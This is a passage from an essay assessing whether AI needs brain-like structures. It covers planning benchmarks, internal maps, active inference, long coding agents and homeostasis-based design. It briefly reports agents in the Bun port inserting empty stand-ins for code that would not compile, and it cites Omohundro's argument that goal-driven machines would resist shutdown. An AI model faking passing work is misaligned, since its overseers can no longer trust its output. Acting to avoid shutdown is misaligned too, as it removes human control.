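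Two findings suggested that a lack of practice did not fully explain the failure. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had not reached their output limit. And when the researchers gave the models a correct procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi, they still failed at about the same number of disks. Shojaee and colleagues inferred that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities, and suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers".

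Lawsen (2025) quickly replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting Claude Opus with most of the writing. The reply's most damaging point was that the Apple team had penalized models for failing impossible versions of River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people.

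Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of tokens. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks take at least 32,767 moves, or about 330,000 tokens at ten tokens per move. The limit in Apple's tests was about 64,000 tokens. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that would print the moves, several models wrote a correct one, though this was only a small trial.

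But the limit can't explain most of the collapse. Models began to fail at around eight disks, which takes 255 moves and about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that the models ended their answers early rather than running out of tokens. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested that explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still failed at around eight disks. Two copies working together did worse. They had trouble with as few as four disks and often moved disks back and forth endlessly. So adding copies of a model does not by itself provide the kind of control that MAP's specialized modules did.

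In River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro could reliably get 100 pairs across when the boat held four people. The hardest solvable cases were those with only four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

Even a small error rate can make a model fail a long puzzle. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time and one mistake ends the attempt, it will finish seven disks 28% of the time, eight disks 8% of the time and ten disks about once in 29,000 attempts. On a graph, this would look like a sudden collapse, even though the model was equally good at every move. Asking for a few moves at a time doesn't remove this problem, because the errors still accumulate. Accumulated errors can't be the whole explanation, since the models also wrote less as the puzzles got harder, but they make a score of zero on a long puzzle weak evidence that a model can't plan.

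The Apple results therefore came partly from an error in the test and partly from a real weakness in carrying out long procedures. They were a poor predictor of how later models would perform. GPT-5, released two months later, produced valid plans of more than 200 steps in Corrêa and colleagues' tests, including one of 1,729 steps. These plans were for different puzzles, so they don't show that the Tower of Hanoi had become easy, but they are evidence against a general limit of a few hundred moves.

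### Do the models have maps?

Researchers can't tell from a high score whether a model has a map or only a good way of producing routes. They have to look at what happens inside it. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) did this in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* by changing the internal states of 11 open models partway through a problem.

In one experiment, researchers gave a model the text "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol." They then replaced the numbers the model had computed at the first "Beth" with those it had computed for "Eve" in a different prompt, where Eve's mother was Daisy. The model then treated Alice as Eve's mother and still gave Carol as Alice's granddaughter, so Eve had taken Beth's place in the family. If the model had stored each relationship as a fact attached to a name, it should have treated Daisy as Eve's mother. The model evidently represented the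 structure of the family separately from the names, much as the hippocampus, according to some theories, separates the layout of a place from what is in it.

A second experiment tested whether the models stored that structure by giving each person a position in a coordinate system, as grid cells seem to do for places, or by keeping a list of links and combining them when a question required it. The researchers replaced the state for Carol with one from a prompt in which Beth was Alice's mother. A stored position would have carried over Carol's old relationship to Alice, but the models mostly still answered "granddaughter". The models appear to use links, like the list of connections between rooms in the earlier example, although some answers, mainly about families, fit stored positions better.

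These families had only three members, so the experiments don't show that models build accurate maps of large networks. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Yann LeCun argued in 2022 that models that predict one token after another lack world models in principle. The experiments are evidence against this strongest form of the opposing view, because the models built an internal structure and reasoned from it. However, a world model includes much more than a family tree, such as how objects move.

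Whether a model learns a map seems to depend on its training. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) compared small models trained on random walks through a space with others trained only on shortest paths. The random-walk models developed a general, map-like representation, while the shortest-path models learned rules that worked well but were closely tied to the kinds of problem in their training. Tolman's rats had also wandered through the maze before it contained a reward.

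Models can also put a map into words. In *How language models extrapolate outside the training data* (2024), models that learned to write out a map of a grid before choosing a route could handle larger grids than any they had trained on, but models trained on ordinary step-by-step reasoning could not. No general-purpose model in the study could learn the technique from a few examples. Qin and colleagues point out that a reasoning model can refer back to each intermediate step it writes, so it may keep revising its map while using it.

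### Whether the missing part was a prefrontal cortex

Momennejad and colleagues' conclusion was fair as a description of the models of 2023. GPT-4 planned badly, and even in 2025, GPT-4.1, which lacked the extra training in reasoning, solved none of the disguised competition tasks. The statement that language models need a hippocampus and a prefrontal cortex is wrong if it means that planning requires parts modeled on those regions. DeepSeek-R1 has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary language model, and differs only in its training, yet it did better than V3 on Apple's moderately hard puzzles.

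A looser reading is that a planner needs some process that proposes steps, checks them and goes back when one fails. Reasoning models do write text that does this, and nothing so far contradicts the claim that hard planning requires it. Momennejad and colleagues deserve some credit for saying in 2023 that the models had most of the component skills but lacked control over them, and MAP showed how much checking could add a year before o1 appeared. But Kambhampati's group also saw the need for checking, and their work came from computer science.

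The improvement came from training rather than from either group's remedy. Both remedies put the control outside the model, in a program that decided what to ask next or whether to accept a plan. OpenAI and DeepSeek instead rewarded models for correct answers, and the models learned to check their work and backtrack as a result. Nobody had to specify a Monitor or decide which brain region it should resemble. The likeness to prefrontal control is only in what the models write, and it isn't evidence that they have separate internal parts for proposing and checking, as the cortex may have.

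The competition tasks leave out much of what people use the prefrontal cortex for. They list every object, every allowed action and the goal, so a model only has to check whether a move is legal and brings the goal closer. Someone running a research project also has to judge whether the goal is still worth pursuing, and the AI agents that spent days on unpublished research questions judged this badly.

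## Active inference and the claim that language models lack agency

People set the questions, deadline and budget for the AI agents that did badly at open-ended research. Neuroscientists who work on a theory called active inference had already argued that language models lack agency. In their view, an animal comes to understand the world by acting on it for its own reasons, whereas a language model learns from a record of what people have done.

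Karl Friston of University College London developed active inference to explain perception, learning and action with one principle, that organisms do all three to keep their sensations close to what they expect.

### Prediction, surprise and free energy

According to the theory, a brain has a generative model, a set of beliefs about what causes its sensations and how likely each cause is. The model predicts what the senses will pick up next, and any mismatch is a prediction error. In the textbook *Active Inference: The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston describe two ways an organism can reduce this error. It can revise its beliefs to fit what it senses, which is perception, or act on the world to bring about the sensations it predicted.

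"Expect" here also covers goals. *Active inference goes to school* (Di Paolo, White and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of body temperature. A human body in effect expects to be at about 37°C, and when it is colder than that, shivering or asking for a blanket reduces the error.

The theory measures surprise as minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. This is the same penalty that language models minimize in pretraining. An animal usually can't calculate its surprise, since it would have to add up every possible cause of what it senses. It can instead minimize a quantity called variational free energy, which is never lower than the surprise. Wen (2025), in *The Missing Reward*, gives the formula:

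F = D_KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s)] − E_Q[ln P(o|s)]

Here o is the sensation and s is its possible causes. P(s) is what the animal believed about those causes before the sensation, and Q(s) is what it believes now. D_KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, so the first term measures how much the animal's beliefs changed. The second term is large when the new beliefs explain the sensation badly. Free energy is low when the animal can explain what it sensed without changing its beliefs more than it has to.

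Suppose a mouse thinks there is a 20% chance that a cat is nearby and an 80% chance that there is only wind. Then it hears a rustle. A cat would make such a sound 90% of the time, and wind alone 10%.

| Belief after the rustle | Change of mind | Failure to explain | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% cat | 0 | 1.86 | 1.86 |
| 69% cat | 0.57 | 0.78 | 1.35 |
| 100% cat | 1.61 | 0.11 | 1.71 |

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, gives 69%, and free energy is lowest there, at 1.35. The mouse had put the overall chance of a rustle at 26%, so its surprise is −ln 0.26, also 1.35.

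A well-known objection is that an animal could avoid surprise by hiding forever in a dark, silent room. The usual reply is that animals also expect to be fed, so the room would soon become surprising.

### Looking before choosing

To choose an action, an animal has to estimate what it will sense afterward. The theory scores each plan π by its expected free energy, where lower is better:

G(π) = −E[information gain] − E[ln P(o|C)]

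The information gain is the distance between the animal's beliefs before and after it sees the result, again measured by D_KL. C stands for the animal's preferences, which the theory writes as probabilities, high for outcomes the animal wants and low for those it dislikes. A plan can therefore score well by leading to preferred outcomes, reducing uncertainty, or doing both.

*Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026), which Friston co-wrote, uses a simple maze to show how this works. Cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and an electric shock is on the other side. A cue shows which side has the cheese. Going left or right traps the agent there, and it can plan only one move ahead.

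The preferences in this calculation are made up: 0.70 for cheese, 0.04 for a shock and 0.13 for each of the two possible cues.

| First move | Information gain | Average of −ln(preference) | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 0 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Look at the cue | 0.69 | 2.04 | 1.35 |

Going left or right has no information gain in this model because the agent is then trapped and can't use what it learns. If only outcomes counted, the agent would gamble, which scores 1.79 against 2.04 for looking first (lower is better). The value of information makes it look first, and its next move is then certain to get the cheese. This result depends on the preferences, and with 0.10 for a shock and 0.10 for each cue, the agent would gamble anyway.

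An ordinary reward-maximizing program that could plan two moves ahead would also check the cue, because it would get more cheese by first learning where the cheese is. Active inference gives a neat account of curiosity, but other methods can produce the same behavior.

### The argument that generative AI is passive

In 2024, Pezzulo, Parr, Friston, the philosopher Andy Clark and one other researcher applied the theory to generative AI in *Generating meaning*. They argue that brains and generative AI systems both build models that predict their input, but an organism's model also has to keep a body alive, so it must predict and control the results of the organism's own actions. Each action then tests the model. A squirrel that misjudges a branch, for example, finds out when it jumps. Generative AI systems learn from data without intervening in the world, so they lack what the paper calls a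 "solid bedrock" that is essential to genuine understanding.

Babies provide some evidence that acting helps with understanding. At three months, they can't grasp objects well and don't understand other people's reaching as having a goal. Di Paolo and colleagues cite an experiment in which babies of that age wore Velcro mittens that let them pick up toys. Afterward, they recognized the same action when an experimenter did it. This shows that action can teach a baby something it hadn't learned by watching, but a very different learner might be able to learn the same thing from trillions of words, which include reports of other people's experiments.

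In *Predictive Minds* (2023), Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov used the same theory to reply to the argument. They pointed out that, according to active inference, a large enough learner can learn complex models of the world just by reducing prediction error. So the theory's central idea was a good reason to expect a lot from language models, although some of its best-known supporters emphasized what the models lacked.

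Kulveit and colleagues also thought passivity was a matter of degree. A language model's output affects the world when someone follows its advice, and some of the results end up on the internet, where a later model may be trained on them. In 2023 that loop took about a year. They expected developers to shorten the loop for commercial reasons and models to become more agent-like as a result. Developers did make models more agent-like, but mostly through reinforcement learning on practice tasks rather than through feedback from everyday use, which Kulveit and colleagues had emphasized.

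The 2024 claim is hard to judge because the paper's abstract names no ability that requires "genuine understanding". Di Paolo and colleagues, including Clark, were more cautious. They said that the language models of the time did not appear to have true understanding, but that near-future systems might be different.

### A possible ceiling on learning from human data

Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025) were also more open in *Shared worlds, shared minds*. Writing mainly about robots, they granted that "agency may be unnecessary" if the data are large and varied enough, since the data could then include every situation that matters. But they suggested that learning only from human data may impose a ceiling, and in the next sentence they claimed without hedging that a system that can never try anything out can't get past "the bounds of its training data" or discover anything new.

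Whether this is right depends on what the bounds are. Suppose five people answer a question independently, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority will be right about 84% of the time. A model that learns to give the majority answer will be more accurate than any of the people it learned from, without doing any experiments. It could also combine two facts when no one person knew both. A limit on entirely new ideas is more plausible, but harder to measure.

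If training on human text limits what a model can do, reinforcement learning gives it a way past that limit. Suppose a model trained on human text tries a common method in 990 of 1,000 attempts at a programming problem and an unusual one in the other ten. If only the unusual method passes the tests, reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to use it. After enough rounds, the model may use it nearly every time, although people rarely do. The model has learned this from the results of its own attempts. It must first happen to try the method, which is why good pretraining helps.

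When the paper appeared in August 2025, this kind of training was already in use in models such as DeepSeek-R1, released that January. The paper's description of training as almost exclusively passive fit pretraining much better than it fit the newest reasoning models.

The mathematical proofs of 2026 therefore don't contradict the claim about a ceiling, because the models weren't trained only on human data. Nor do they confirm it, which would require comparing two equally large models, one of them trained only on human data, on problems that nobody had solved. The closest comparison is R1's advantage over DeepSeek-V3 on moderately hard puzzles. This favors the view of Pezzulo, Parr and Friston, but solving a puzzle is not the same as producing a new idea.

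The idea isn't theirs alone, and they cite David Silver and Richard Sutton, two reinforcement learning researchers who had argued earlier in 2025 that AI should learn from its own experience. Silver had led the work on AlphaZero, which became better than any human at chess and Go by playing against itself.

### Long tasks, and the human share of them

In 2026, software agents began to finish projects that would have taken people months or years. One of the best documented is the port of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to use Rust because it catches many of the memory errors that had been making Bun crash. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Claude translated all 535,496 lines and got them working in 11 days.

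At peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a file, two others checked it for mistakes without seeing the first copy's reasoning, and another made the corrections. The agents then ran Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks, and fixed whatever failed. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23.

Sumner did a good deal too:

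- chose the project and the new language, and decided to translate everything at once while staying close to the original
- spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three files
- watched the work for most of the 11 days, and had the instructions changed when agents overwrote one another's work or put in empty stand-ins for code that wouldn't compile
- checked that the tests were really running, and made the decision to adopt the new code.

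Using the model would have cost about $165,000 at normal prices. Sumner, who works for Anthropic, estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has run on the new version since June, and hardly anyone noticed the switch.

GitHub similarly used Copilot to rewrite the software that runs its Copilot agent. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, reports that the result was 800,000 lines of Rust. The work took about 14.5 weeks, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), partly because GitHub replaced the old code piece by piece and kept releasing new versions. People reviewed the changes in 128 batches averaging more than 6,000 lines each, so they probably relied heavily on automated tests. Jovanović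 (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that headlines credited one engineer and $120,000 of model use.

These projects count against one part of the 2024 argument and are consistent with another. If a system must act and receive feedback on the consequences, then training has at least partly met that condition, because a model trained on coding tasks has run programs and received the resulting errors. An active inference theorist could say that AI improved because developers added what was missing according to the theory.

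But the argument also tied understanding to having a body and staying alive, and the coding models had neither a body nor a life to protect. It treated interaction as the foundation for later knowledge, whereas developers started the models on passive reading and added practice afterward. So if understanding a program means being able to translate it, find its faults and repair them, a model can get there without a body and by reading before it practices. The Bun port can't show whether Claude understands programs in any other sense.

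### Which kind of agency the models lack

"Agency" can mean pursuing a goal over many steps, choosing what to learn, or having interests of one's own. In *The Embodied Hijack*, Macrine (2026) similarly distinguishes how a system generates goals, how it models and solves problems, and how it connects with its environment. Macrine writes that large language models have high intelligence but don't generate goals, while the worm *C. elegans* generates its own goals with minimal intelligence.

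| Sense of agency | Do active inference authors deny it? | Can anyone test it? | AI by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuing a goal over many steps | No; the 2025 paper expected AI agents to do this | Yes, with long tasks | Yes, in software, for goals that people set |
| Choosing what to learn | Yes, in the 2025 paper | Yes, by letting a model choose its own training | In part |
| Having interests of one's own | Yes; Macrine denies that models generate goals | Not from performance alone | Disputed |

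OpenAI's *Harness engineering* reports that the company's coding agent, Codex, regularly worked on one task for more than six hours, often while the engineers slept.

On the second point, Pezzulo, Parr and Friston wrote that models can't choose what to attend to, read or ignore, and can't direct their own learning. This is true of pretraining, where developers pick the documents, but not of an agent at work, which decides which files to open and which tests to run. An agent that reads an error message before changing the code is acting much like the agent in the maze when it checks the cue. During reinforcement learning, such choices also affect what the model learns. But developers still choose the practice tasks, and the agents that tried open-ended research were poor at deciding what was worth finding out.

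The same passage of the 2025 paper says that the models "have no intentions". Agents that spend days on a project behave as if they have many, if an intention is a plan that guides later steps. But if an intention must come from something the agent wants for itself, the claim is about interests, and finishing a task is not evidence for or against it.

Wilson and colleagues try to measure agency using empowerment, which is how much control an agent's actions give it over what it will observe next. At the start of the maze, two of the agent's three moves, left and right, have equally uncertain results, so it has only two distinguishable options, or 1 bit. In the trap it has none, or 0 bits. After it has seen the cue, all three moves have different predictable results, so its empowerment rises to log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. A coding agent with hundreds of commands could presumably score much higher.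 But empowerment doesn't measure where a goal came from, and the researchers gave the agent in the maze its goal of getting cheese.

In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) set the harder standard that an artificial agent should be the source of its own values, needs and goals. They acknowledge that the mathematics of active inference can describe two swinging pendulums as inferring each other's motion, so fitting the mathematics is not enough to make something an agent. They try to distinguish agents from other systems by whether they select actions by their expected consequences, and ultimately by the way living things have to keep themselves going.

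None of this shows that a system without interests of its own must be less capable. If intelligence and goal generation vary independently, as Macrine says, a language model could have no interests and still prove any theorem it was asked to prove.

### Who sets the rewards

The best reply from the active inference side comes from Wen, a researcher at IBM, who argues that reinforcement learning still depends on people because someone has to design the rewards. AlphaZero could improve by itself because the rules of chess determine who has won. Wen calls this "simulated agency". Outside such closed worlds, goals are vague, preferences change and feedback is late or contradictory, so an agent must be able to revise its own objectives. Current AI can't, which Wen calls the "grounded-agency gap".

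This fits the evidence from 2026 better than the claim that language models can't understand. The agents did best where a proof checker or a million tests could check whether they had succeeded, and much worse where they had to judge that for themselves. The Bun port had an unusually complete definition of success, which people had written over several years. But the fit is imperfect, because agents also did poorly at inventing a training method, where success was easy to measure.

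As a remedy, Wen proposes letting a language model supply knowledge of the world while active inference makes the decisions. In Wen's example, a laboratory assistant notices that a mixture has become too acidic. Measuring the acidity and correcting it slowly has an expected free energy of 0.2, compared with 0.4 for asking a person and 0.6 for adding a strong base at once. The assistant measures first because that option has the lowest expected free energy, whereas a program rewarded only for speed might have added the base.

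But the assistant is careful because someone put "avoid spilling corrosive reagents" among its preferences. Wen criticizes reward design because designers must foresee every hazard, but whoever writes the preferences must do the same. Wen suggests stating the preferences broadly in ordinary language and letting the model fill in the details. A standard language model told to be careful with chemicals can also fill in those details.

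The two approaches may also not be very different. According to *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024), any reinforcement learning agent that meets the theory's assumptions behaves exactly like an active inference agent with some set of implicit preferences. The choice could still affect efficiency or how easily people can inspect the agent's reasons. Wen expects active inference to save energy but says this still needs testing. Wen also concedes that hybrids of the two methods had not matched pure reinforcement learning on very large problems such as Go. The company VERSES has tried to demonstrate active inference on a smaller scale with AXIOM, a system that learns simple video games.

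Animals don't create their preferences from scratch either. A mouse wants warmth and food because mice that didn't want them died before breeding.

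## Homeostasis and feeling as conditions for robust intelligence

An animal's wants help keep its temperature, water, blood sugar and much else within the limits it needs to survive. Biologists call this regulation homeostasis. Antonio Damasio, a neuroscientist at the University of Southern California, thinks that a mind registers the state of its body through feelings such as hunger and pain, and that good decisions depend on these feelings. He reached this view by studying patients, long before he applied it to machines.

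### Patients who reasoned well and chose badly

In 1848, an explosion drove an iron rod through the front of the skull of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman. Gage survived with no obvious loss of intellect, but afterward he couldn't hold a job and took financial risks, though historians dispute parts of the story. A modern patient, EVR, lost the same region to a tumor. This region, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, lies above the eye sockets. *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006) recounts that EVR did well on tests of memory, attention and even social knowledge, yet chose unsuitable friends and business partners and couldn't plan ahead.

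EVR and similar patients also had trouble feeling emotion, and Damasio proposed that this explained their bad decisions. According to his somatic marker hypothesis, considering an option brings back some of the bodily reaction that followed similar choices in the past. A sinking feeling marks the option as bad, so the person can drop it and think carefully only about the promising ones. The signal can come from the body itself or from what Damasio calls the "as-if" loop, in which the brain predicts how the body would react.

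Damasio's colleagues tested the idea with the Iowa gambling task, in which players draw 100 cards, each from any of four decks, without knowing the payoffs. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* gives the original order of the cards.

| Deck | Win on every card | Losses in the first ten cards | Result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
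| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players gradually moved to decks C and D, but six patients with damage that included the ventromedial region kept preferring A and B. In a second experiment, healthy players began to sweat slightly more just before they drew from a bad deck. The patients did not, although they reacted normally after wins and losses. In a third, healthy players seemed to avoid the bad decks before they could say why. Half of the patients worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them.

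### Other explanations of the card game

James McClelland, who helped develop the theory of complementary learning systems, was one of the critics. In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, Maia and McClelland (2004) had 20 students play the game and asked them detailed questions, such as how much they expected to win from each deck. The students' answers identified the good decks more reliably than their choices did. Sweating might therefore result from knowing that a deck is risky, and unconscious signals may play no part in the choice, though the experiment couldn't rule them out.

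Another possible explanation for the patients' failure is that they can't drop a habit when it stops working. Deck B's huge loss comes so late that the bad decks look best at first. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards to remove this early advantage, patients did about as well as healthy players. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that a bodily "stop signal" may be what normally makes people drop such habits.

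*Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* (Wright and Rakow, 2023) looked for such a signal in two experiments with 36 people each. The players chose between two machines whose odds changed without warning. They partly adapted to the changes, but their sweating before a choice did not reliably predict whether they would choose well. Results from the original game are a little more favorable. *Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) combined 15 studies and found a correlation of 0.22 between sweating beforehand and success, which accounts for about 5% of the variation between players. The true correlation may be lower, because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published.

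If signals from the body guide decisions, people who receive fewer of them should play worse. Dunn and colleagues describe six patients who played better than healthy people despite a disease that prevents most automatic bodily reactions. Patients with spinal cord injuries in the neck played as well as healthy people. Defenders of the hypothesis can say that other nerves still worked or that the as-if loop took over, but these replies make the hypothesis very hard to disprove.

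The as-if loop also weakens the case for giving a machine a body. If a brain can choose well by predicting a bodily reaction that never occurs, the useful part is the prediction, which a program can store as a number. After ten draws from each deck, a program that averaged its results would value A and B at −$25 a card and C and D at +$25.

### Machines with something to lose

Damasio and Kingson Man, a colleague at the same university, turned to AI in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (Man and Damasio, 2019). AI researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. Man and Damasio asked "whose goals?" and answered that an agent in an unpredictable world should have its own overall goal of preserving itself. They proposed robots inspired by homeostasis and built using soft robotics, whose flexible materials can register damage. Such a robot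 would sense a sharp edge as a threat and a charging point as food, so what it sensed would mean something to it.

They predicted that these machines would have equivalents of feelings and work better across a range of environments. In a Science News article excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project, they suggested that a robot concerned with its own survival "might creatively solve the challenges that it encounters". This claim is tentative and concerns robustness. They did not forecast that machines without needs would stop improving.

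A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its dock when its battery runs low, but this does not make it generally intelligent. Man and Damasio want more than this, a machine whose failures damage its own ability to cope. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) defines a vulnerable body as one whose worsening condition makes it harder for the agent to look after itself.

### A classifier that sets its own learning rate

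Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tried to build this kind of vulnerability into a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. A digit from 5 to 9 would raise the network's learning rate, the size of the steps by which training changes the weights, and a digit from 0 to 4 would lower it. At regular intervals, such as every 100 images, the network could accept or refuse the current digit's effect. The program decided by trying both learning rates on the most recent images and keeping the one that gave more correct answers.

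The researchers then repeatedly swapped labels, so that every picture of a zero might now count as a "nine". With no swaps, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate did slightly better. With a swap every 100 images, the ordinary network fell almost to the level of guessing, while the self-regulating one kept improving. When stable and unstable periods alternated, the self-regulating network quickly raised its learning rate in the unstable periods but tended not to lower it afterward.

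The network had only two hidden layers, with 80 and 60 units, and was tested on two sets of simple images. Man and colleagues compared it with networks whose learning rate was fixed or drifted randomly, but not with one trained using Adam, a standard method that adjusts step sizes automatically. They argued that methods like Adam rely on past errors, which become misleading once the labels have changed. But a higher fixed rate might also have coped with the label swaps, since fast learning helps when what a network has learned soon becomes wrong.

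The network may also not have been very vulnerable. In the published pseudocode, the network's label for the digit determines whether it tests a higher or a lower rate, even if that label is wrong, and it adopts only the change it has just tested. Mistaking a 3 for an 8 therefore can't lead to an untested change in the rate, although the paper describes such mistakes as the danger. The digits do little more than determine which direction the network tests next, and choosing the direction at random might have worked nearly as well.

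### Needs as rewards

Later work mostly uses reinforcement learning. In its homeostatic form, the drive D measures how far an agent's internal state is from its ideal, or set point, and the reward is proportional to how much an action reduces that drive:

reward = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose an agent's energy is 6, its set point is 10, each meal adds 2, and D is the square of the distance from the set point. The first meal reduces D from 16 to 4, for a reward of 12. The second reduces D to 0, for a reward of 4. The third overshoots the set point and raises D to 4, for a reward of −4. An agent that got a point for each meal instead would keep eating indefinitely.

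*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents with a separate learner for each need, all competing to choose the next action. The results suggest that this design is more efficient in complex environments. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* put vulnerable agents together in simple simulated worlds. The agents helped a partner only when its distress also disturbed their own internal state, not when they merely saw it. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes that the rewards of more practical machines include a penalty for leaving safe internal limits. All of this is far smaller in scale than the training of a leading AI model.

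The formula shows that a need can be a reward signal. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proved in 2014 that seeking reward is equivalent to keeping the body stable when rewards are defined this way. Man and colleagues still distinguish the two, writing that "the object of the game is simply to keep playing the game". Yet their network kept whichever learning rate gave more correct answers, a standard the researchers chose.

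The rewards used to train language models resemble a need less closely. A reward for a correct proof has no set point, so the thousandth proof earns as much reward as the first. The reward also normally stops when training does. DeepSeek-R1 gets no reward for answering a user, whereas an animal's hunger is present while it acts. The model keeps a trained preference, which is a tendency to act in ways that were rewarded during training. This preference can keep an agent working for hours until every test passes, but failing does not damage the agent's weights. Trained preferences can therefore direct behavior as needs do, without making the system depend on the outcome.

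Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to protect itself, because it can't achieve the goal if someone switches it off. If so, an agent doesn't need a wish to survive before it can have goals. Man and colleagues recognized the danger of robots that look after themselves and suggested also giving them empathy.

### Intelligence and consciousness

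Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist at the University of Cape Town, treats feeling as the basis of the whole mind. In the 2021 book *The Hidden Spring*, Solms argues that consciousness begins with feelings that arise in the upper brainstem. Small injuries there can end consciousness, while children born with almost no cortex still wake, smile and get upset. Damasio cites similar evidence about the brainstem in Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026). But the injuries alone can't show that feelings arise in the brainstem, because it might only support activity elsewhere that produces them.

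Solms thinks feelings help an animal choose what to do. Drinking can't make up for a lack of air, so the animal has to keep deciding which need comes first. In a familiar situation habit may be enough, but in a new one the animal must try something and feel whether things are getting better or worse. This suggests that a machine without feelings would handle new situations badly. But a program can also rank several needs, measure how well each is being met, and change what it does when those measurements get worse. If doing this well counts as feeling, no capable machine could be a counterexample to the theory. Solms thinks a machine could have feelings, and has worked on building an artificial agent that does.

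Other skeptics about machine consciousness make no claim about ability, so their positions give no reason to expect AI's abilities to level off. Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* asks whether AI could be "not only intelligent, but also conscious" and argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive. Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who supports integrated information theory, holds that consciousness depends on a system's physical structure of causes and effects, and that an ordinary computer could therefore match human intelligence without experiencing anything.

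Damasio's recent statements are also mainly about consciousness. In *Maybe Consciousness Is Not That Hard*, Cooperman (2026) quotes a line about artificial minds from Damasio's new book: "They have nothing to lose." Damasio told Nautilus that a robot could become conscious, though not in the way people are. He did not name any task that a robot would fail without feelings.

Ali Minai, a computer engineer at the University of Cincinnati who models the hippocampus, wrote in a statement published by Fellous and colleagues in January 2026 that agents with general intelligence "must have real autonomy". Minai argued that this autonomy requires, among other things, drives, affective states and goals generated from within, and that an agent without these is only "a simulacrum of intelligence". In the same report, Fellous made the weaker claim that artificial emotions could make AI more efficient,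 quicker to adapt and more inclined to seek knowledge without a prompt.

If Minai's requirements are meant to apply to difficult intellectual work, they are wrong. Claude had no body to protect and no engineered needs, yet it made a crucial suggestion for the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released in November 2026. No AI yet has the full range of human abilities, so nothing has contradicted the claim about general intelligence. But if Minai counts autonomy as part of general intelligence, no test of ability will contradict it. Someone could also reply that Claude may have feelings nobody designed. That reply would keep the idea that intelligence needs feeling but abandon the idea that feeling needs a living body.

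### Would something to lose make AI more reliable?

The claim about robustness is harder to dismiss. The patient EVR did well on tests but managed his life badly, which seems to resemble the problem with the AI agents that could do all the engineering for a research project but couldn't choose a promising direction. When reviewers criticized their experiments, these agents added caveats and carried on, like the gambling patients who kept drawing from decks they knew were bad.

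But similar symptoms can have different causes. About one in five healthy adults also does badly at the gambling task, with body and feelings intact. Between 2023 and 2026, developers made models much better at planning without giving them anything to lose. The agents' poor judgment in research may reflect how little practice they get at tasks where success is hard to score.

A fair test would give three copies of the same model equal amounts of training. The first would earn rewards only for its tasks. The second would also have a supply of memory and computing time that bad decisions used up, making it less capable. The third would receive the same information about a falling supply and the same penalties, but keep its full abilities. Researchers would then test each copy on long jobs whose rules changed without warning, restoring its full memory and computing time before each job. If Man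 and Damasio are right, the second copy should perform best. If the third does as well as the second, the benefit comes from an extra reward signal, and engineers can get that benefit without making the machine vulnerable.

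## AI projects built on theories of the brain

If general intelligence requires a brain-like design, people who build AI that way should eventually overtake people who don't. Jeff Hawkins's company Numenta started from a theory of the cortex, Henry Markram set out to simulate a whole human brain, and the company VERSES built on active inference. None of them had overtaken deep learning by December 2026. Each project may have copied the wrong features of the brain, so these results don't refute the claim. They are stronger evidence against another assumption all three shared, that neuroscientists already knew enough to build something better than deep learning.

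### Columns that vote

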